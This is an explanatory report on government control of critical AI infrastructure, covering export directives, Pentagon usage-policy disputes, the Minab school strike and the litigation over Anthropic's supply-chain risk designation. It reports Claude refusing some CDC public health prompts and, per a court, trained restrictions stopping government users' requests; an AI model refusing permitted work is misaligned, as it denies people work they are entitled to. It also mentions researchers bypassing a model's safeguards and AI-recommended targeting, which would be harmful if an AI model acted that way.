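# Government control of critical AI infrastructure and relations with private AI developers

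## What critical AI infrastructure is and what it means to control it

Critical AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres, power, cloud services, model weights and access systems whose loss or misuse would seriously harm the public. Private companies build and run most of it, and public bodies increasingly rely on what those companies sell. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) told federal officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber security tools, including some of the most capable AI models. A government that uses such a model depends on something it neither built nor owns. Control over what the model may do could rest with the developer, the company whose machines run it, the agency that pays for it, or the state where all of them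 do business.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, measured in operations or in chips and their power. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model.

### The layers

Writers divide the AI supply chain differently. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, counts five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), according to *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses four, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has six categories, including training data and security. For questions of control, it makes most sense to divide the chain by who could halt the work, which also gives five layers.

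AI infrastructure starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI developers use, but other companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step of the supply chain and found it modest among model developers and cloud platforms but severe in these upstream industries. Akimitsu argues that a rise in the price of such an input barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether.

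Chips need data centres and electricity. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of the data centres, and newer builders such as SpaceX own others. Power utilities and local planning authorities also influence whether a data centre can be built and run. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity a developer has under contract from the capacity that already has power and permits.

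Customers rent computing power in those buildings through cloud services, and the same three companies are the main sellers. Developers use these services to train and run models, and governments use them to access those models.

The developer normally holds the model weights and keeps them secret, but it can also share them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a range from a closed interface, through weights shared only with approved recipients, to open weights that anyone may download, and treats the choice among these as itself an act of governance. Releasing open weights is hard to undo, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

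The last layer is deployment and access, which includes the accounts, interfaces, filters and identity checks through which people reach a running model. The developer usually runs this layer, though a cloud company may do so instead. In defence work, another company often stands between the developer and the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that security-cleared contractors and system integrators build the operational systems the government uses, which contain the developer's model.

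### Six kinds of control

To control one of these layers can mean any of six things:

- Owning: having title to the asset, or shares in the company that has it.
- Operating: running it from day to day, with the practical ability to switch it off.
- Permitting: deciding whether someone may do a particular thing with it, such as export or release it.
- Setting terms of use: writing the contract rules on what customers may do with it. A developer's version of these rules is its usage policy.
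- Inspecting: testing the model, reading the records or questioning the staff.
- Excluding: shutting a supplier out of a market or a set of contracts.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that owning part of an AI company may bring little control over it. Fortune (2026), using a company filing from April, put the stake at about $74 billion on paper. Of that, $32 billion was non-voting preferred stock and the rest was convertible notes, which are debt that can later convert into shares. Neither gives Amazon a vote on what Claude may do. Amazon probably has more influence as a supplier, because Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade.

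Different companies can operate the same model. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud arm, began offering Claude Fable 5 in June, customers could use it through Bedrock, Amazon's own service, which keeps their data within AWS infrastructure, or through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that later model is available on Google Cloud in one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. An agency that has bought "Claude on an American cloud" cannot tell from that description which company can cut it off. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar distinction on a national scale, between legal control over data and jurisdiction and operational control over data centres, networks and power, and argues that a state needs both. A state also needs both to control a single model, because an order to switch it off has no effect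 until the operator obeys.

The UK's AI Security Institute can test new models only when their developers agree, and it has no power to permit or refuse their release. It helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran in September, reported that the White House had asked the two developers to keep new models from the institute until US systems were secure. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

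Excluding a supplier from government contracts is narrower than refusing it a permit, because an excluded supplier can still sell to everyone else. A refused permit stops the act itself, whoever the customer is. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it lets the government exclude them from covered contracts. Four months later, Anthropic was releasing its newest model to the general public.

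### The main public bodies

In the United States, several of the relevant offices belong to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

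Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency directs the defence of civilian federal networks. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps find, and the Department of War buys AI for the armed forces. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its National Cyber Director's office advise the president and deal with developers directly.

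The AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models.

### One release, layer by layer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At each layer somebody could have stopped it, though at very different speeds.

Withholding chips would not have stopped Fable 5 from running, because the chips it ran on were already installed. If a manufacturer had refused to deliver more chips, or a government had denied the manufacturer an export licence, the training of later models would have slowed over months or years.

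The owner of a data centre could have withdrawn Anthropic's capacity there in about three months. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month, and either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the loss of one provider would probably have left the model running with less spare capacity.

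A cloud company could have removed the model faster, but only from its own platform. Amazon, which runs Bedrock, can technically remove a model from it at once, though its contract with Anthropic may limit this. Customers could then have switched to Anthropic's own platform. Availability did differ between platforms in July, when Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three big clouds "as quickly as possible".

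Because Anthropic held the weights, it could have stopped the release at any moment, on its own and without notice. It used that power later in the year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company postponed its next frontier model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow longer if the company's safety and security work was not far enough along by January.

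The release did not require a permit from any American official. The executive order sets up a voluntary scheme in which a developer may give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Trusted partners are organisations that may use such a model before its general release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models.

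The US government stopped Fable 5 by using export law at the access layer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, and the export restriction ended up cutting off Americans too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the letter followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

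European regulators could not have ordered anything of the kind in June, because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can now demand documents (Article 91), then evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary (Article 92), and then require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Withdrawing a model through the formal powers would likely take weeks at least.

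### Legal power and leverage

A legal power is authority that a statute, regulation or contract gives someone. A court can enforce it or strike down its use. Leverage is the ability to get one's way without such authority. It can come from a contract the other side wants to keep, a licence it will need next year, a threat, or the prospect of bad publicity.

The Commerce letter was an exercise of legal power, though a doubtful one. Lawyers call it an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement binds that company without any published rule. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) names the two grounds in the letter. One is a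 section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls over emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm sees problems with both. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and a bill before Congress would grant the authority the letter assumes. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter's directive set aside. Until a court rules, an order with a weak legal basis can take effect as quickly as one with a strong basis. Anthropic disagreed with this order but complied the same day.

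The government used only leverage to influence the release of OpenAI's next model. In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman telling staff that the government would be approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, and that it had agreed because this looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. The letter to Anthropic was then two weeks old, and someone at OpenAI very likely had it in mind.

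The general release came on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a green light, and a White House official objected to the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally right, since the executive order creates no licence. But OpenAI had held back a finished product for about two weeks because officials asked it to, so the request achieved much of what a licence would have.

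The difference matters most to anyone who wants to object. Anthropic's customer could challenge a directive in court, whereas a customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could only complain about a company's decision. The terms of such cooperation can also stay hidden from the public. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

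## Terms of use when the military buys a model

A developer that sells a model to the armed forces can try to keep some control over its use through the contract. A usage policy binds a government only because the government, or the contractor that supplies it, has agreed to it. If the government breaks the policy, the developer can complain, end the contract where its terms allow, or sue. American courts usually award money for a breach by the federal government, but they rarely order it to keep its promise. A developer that sells through a contractor is in a weaker position because it usually has no contract with the government to enforce.

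### Policy, safeguard and veto

Claude reached the armed forces largely through contractors. This account comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over its later exclusion, and neither side disputes most of it. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

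Technical safeguards can restrict a model's answers regardless of what the contract permits. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the commercial version also has software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to get the model running for public health work. Claude Gov has far fewer of these safeguards. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

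The district court called the two prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Once the model was on the department's systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. Anthropic could only train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

Anthropic's limits were rules about kinds of use, fixed in advance, but the department accused the company of also wanting a veto, meaning the right to approve or stop a particular operation. The department's best evidence is a declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike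 having a company executive decide about a live operation. However, the department would have needed to call only about uses the contract otherwise prohibited, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. The department had also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force.

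The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. The clause would also cover the department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email.

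An any-lawful-use clause matters only when a use is legal but the vendor objects to it. Amodei thought both prohibitions covered such uses. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble such data into detailed profiles of very many people. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Department policy does not ban such weapons outright, but Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude could not yet be used in them safely.

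On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a department-wide rule. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed defence of the two limits. He said they reflected knowledge of how the models fail and that he had no wish to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

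A dispute over one operation worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), an executive at Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, interpreted a question from Anthropic as disapproval of the model's use in a raid and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising concerns about specific operations with the department, or with industry partners beyond routine technical discussions. The court could not tell from the government's evidence whether the question was about performance, morality or something else. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

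Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access requested. The deadline passed without a deal.

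### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The American military reportedly used Claude in the attack (Angelo, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, 2026), even though President Trump had just told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System (Defense One, 2026). Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Pentagon AI chief's account in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets.

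The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the sites struck on the first day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts reach 175. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so explanations of the strike rely largely on unnamed officials.

Most explanations of the Minab school strike begin with the military's use of old data. The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. The Decoder reports that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. According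 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts about it.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target. Other accounts give AI a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review named three contributing causes: reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. That is a weaker finding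 than the headline suggests. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also describes AI-assisted targeting as one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

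These explanations can all be true at once. Software that draws on an outdated list will recommend outdated targets, and a hurried reviewer may approve them. None of these explanations shows whether Claude, rather than another part of Maven, had anything to do with the school.

Asked about Minab in a June interview, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web fairly objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether that principle was followed. Amodei was probably relying on what the military says about its procedures, and the contract gave him no better source of information.

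Better information might not have changed much. Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not helping a person choose targets. If an officer approved the strike on the school, Claude could have recommended the site without breaching the contract. Much then depends on how carefully the officer reviewed the target. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and some targets were presumably on file before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, was more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm. A buyer could write those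 features into a contract more easily than a vendor could impose them.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

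The contract supports those red lines only in part. It prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition doesn't apply where none of them requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim under contract law. The published wording gives the claim uneven support. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date.

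On 2 March the parties added that the department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. The addition directly addresses the use of data brokers, but not Amodei's other worry, that a model might gather more than its user intended, because such collection would not be intentional. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

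OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, over which it keeps "full discretion", and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It says this lets it check that nobody crosses the red lines, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement excludes. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre can still pick targets for weapons elsewhere.

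The agreement Google signed in April allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A spokesperson said Google still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". If that condition applies to both uses, Google's stated principle would allow supervised mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

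In 2018, after employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Palantir took over the work. Fortune reported that Google's leadership held firm when nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal. Google can still refuse particular projects. In February it left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

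Little of the wording of the terms for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is public beyond the phrase "any lawful purpose". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which DefenseScoop (2026) dates to 1 May, lists xAI's parent, SpaceX, among eight companies that will supply AI "for lawful operational use". It mentions no vendor limits for any of them. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief disclosed the military's use of xAI's Grok model in Project Maven against Iran.

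### Starlink and Microsoft

Other technology companies have limited a military's use of their services during a conflict. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided over SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, but Starlink did not work near the Crimean coast. Ukrainian officials asked Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to extend the coverage. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but Isaacson then corrected this because coverage near the coast had never been on.

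Musk decided whether one particular attack could go ahead as planned, which is what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to do. Musk could do this because SpaceX ran the Starlink network and controlled where it worked. Anthropic had no such control. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to Starlink, since OpenAI operates the safeguards that the department's requests pass through, but the department accepted it. Musk also declined to add a service for a foreign government, whereas Anthropic was setting conditions on a service it already supplied to its own country's armed forces.

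Microsoft has enforced its terms of use against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry.

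The Microsoft case is closer to Anthropic's because it also involved a contractual ban on mass surveillance. Microsoft also learned of the problem from journalists, and Smith said that the company had not looked at the customer's content. But its business records showed how much storage the ministry used and where, and it could turn the services off. Anthropic had no such records for Claude on classified networks and could not turn it off there. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. The Department of War would find it harder to leave a supplier that quickly when the model is part of a system like Maven, and President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products allowed it six months.

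## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. A supply-chain risk designation goes further by letting officials keep the supplier's products out of covered contracts even when another company is selling them to the government. Claude reached the armed forces mostly through contractors, so Anthropic probably had more to lose from a designation than from the end of its own agreement with the Department of War.

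Debarment concerns a supplier's conduct rather than its products. If an official finds that a company has, for example, committed fraud or badly failed on earlier contracts, agencies across the government refuse it new work, generally for up to three years. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first. A ban on third parties' dealings is broader still, because private companies risk losing government business if they trade with the supplier at all. In early 2026, the Trump administration tried measures close to each of these against Anthropic within a week.

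### The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE

American officials first used exclusion on a large scale against Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. The committee published no proof that either company had spied through its equipment, but it worried about what the Chinese government could make them do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 increased this worry because it obliged organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Network operators rely on their vendors for years of software updates and repairs, so a vendor under orders from its government would have many opportunities to eavesdrop or disable equipment.

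Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that relied on Huawei or ZTE products as an essential component, in section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The ban took effect in August 2019. From August 2020, agencies also could not sign contracts with companies that used such products themselves, even if only for work unrelated to the government. Huawei argued in court that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, reasoning that doing business with the federal government is a privilege, not a right.

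The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, keeps a "covered list" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The first version, in March 2021, named Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. Operators cannot spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and since November 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise new models of it for sale. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove equipment that small carriers had already installed. In 2022 the FCC put the cost of the claims it had approved at $4.98 billion, and Congress did not agree to cover the gap until December 2024.

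Britain first tried to limit Huawei without excluding it. In January 2020 ministers planned to cap its share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35 per cent. That May, US export rules cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials could no longer be confident about its future products. In July the government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove it all by the end of 2027. It expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

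The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to enforce this. A minister may designate a vendor, considering matters such as who owns it and where it is based, and may then direct operators on how far they can use its equipment. Each direction must be necessary for national security and proportionate. The minister must consult those affected where practicable and safe. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover. The government designated Huawei in October 2022 and sent directions to 35 operators.

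Britain excluded Huawei without finding a back door, although engineers had inspected the company's code for a decade at a dedicated centre in Banbury. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused them. As in the United States, the case for exclusion rested mainly on a foreign state's power over the vendor.

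### The two statutes used against Anthropic

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes in early March. The law firm Jones Walker describes section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code as a narrow defence statute and section 4713 of title 41 as a provision for the whole federal procurement system. Both require a written determination that exclusion is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". They differ in most other ways:

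| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War | The head of any agency covered by the act |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts it covers | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
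| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | No statutory duty to give notice first | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security interests require delay |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

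The history of section 3252 suggests that it was meant to guard against hidden attacks. In 2010 the Senate committee behind it worried that a global technology industry had left the department open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The section lets the secretary exclude a company from work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor, but not bar the company from working for other agencies or tell contractors to stop dealing with it.

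Section 3252 also restricts court review when the department limits what it discloses. An article in Lawfare argued that this restriction might protect only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had several ways around it in any case. The department eventually filed the entire record on the public docket.

### The California ruling of 27 August

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Some agencies had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a security risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with it. By the time the formal letters reached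 Anthropic on 4 March, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to remove Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation and to the orders of Trump and Hegseth. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August.

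The ban on third parties dealing with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, but she refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and contractors were already reconsidering their work with Anthropic. The company estimated that if the combined measures took effect again, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

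Lin then found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech had been a substantial motive for that response. Much of the evidence of motive came from the government. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had begun acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

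The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic had imposed usage limits for two years while the department praised its work and gave it a security clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. This timing is good evidence but not conclusive, because the department had only begun to demand permission for all lawful uses the previous autumn, and that change could also explain why it came to see the existing limits as a problem.

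The second constitutional finding concerned due process. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it owed the company notice and a hearing first unless the matter was urgent, and Lin saw no urgency. A hearing would also have been useful because Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company had no technical means of doing either.

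Lin also held that the department had misused section 3252. She reasoned that the statute covers an adversary's covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also failed to give Congress the required discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

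Several events made Lin doubt that the stated reasons were the real ones. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The government's explanation changed too. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but by the summer the government's lawyers were speaking of a "poisoned" future version.

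Lin set the designation aside and barred the agencies that had taken part from carrying out the orders. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

The section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout. In April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) refused to suspend it, even though the three judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

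In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority accepted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

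Katsas then had to show that this conduct fell under Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department could not keep using models that "remain trapped in amber".

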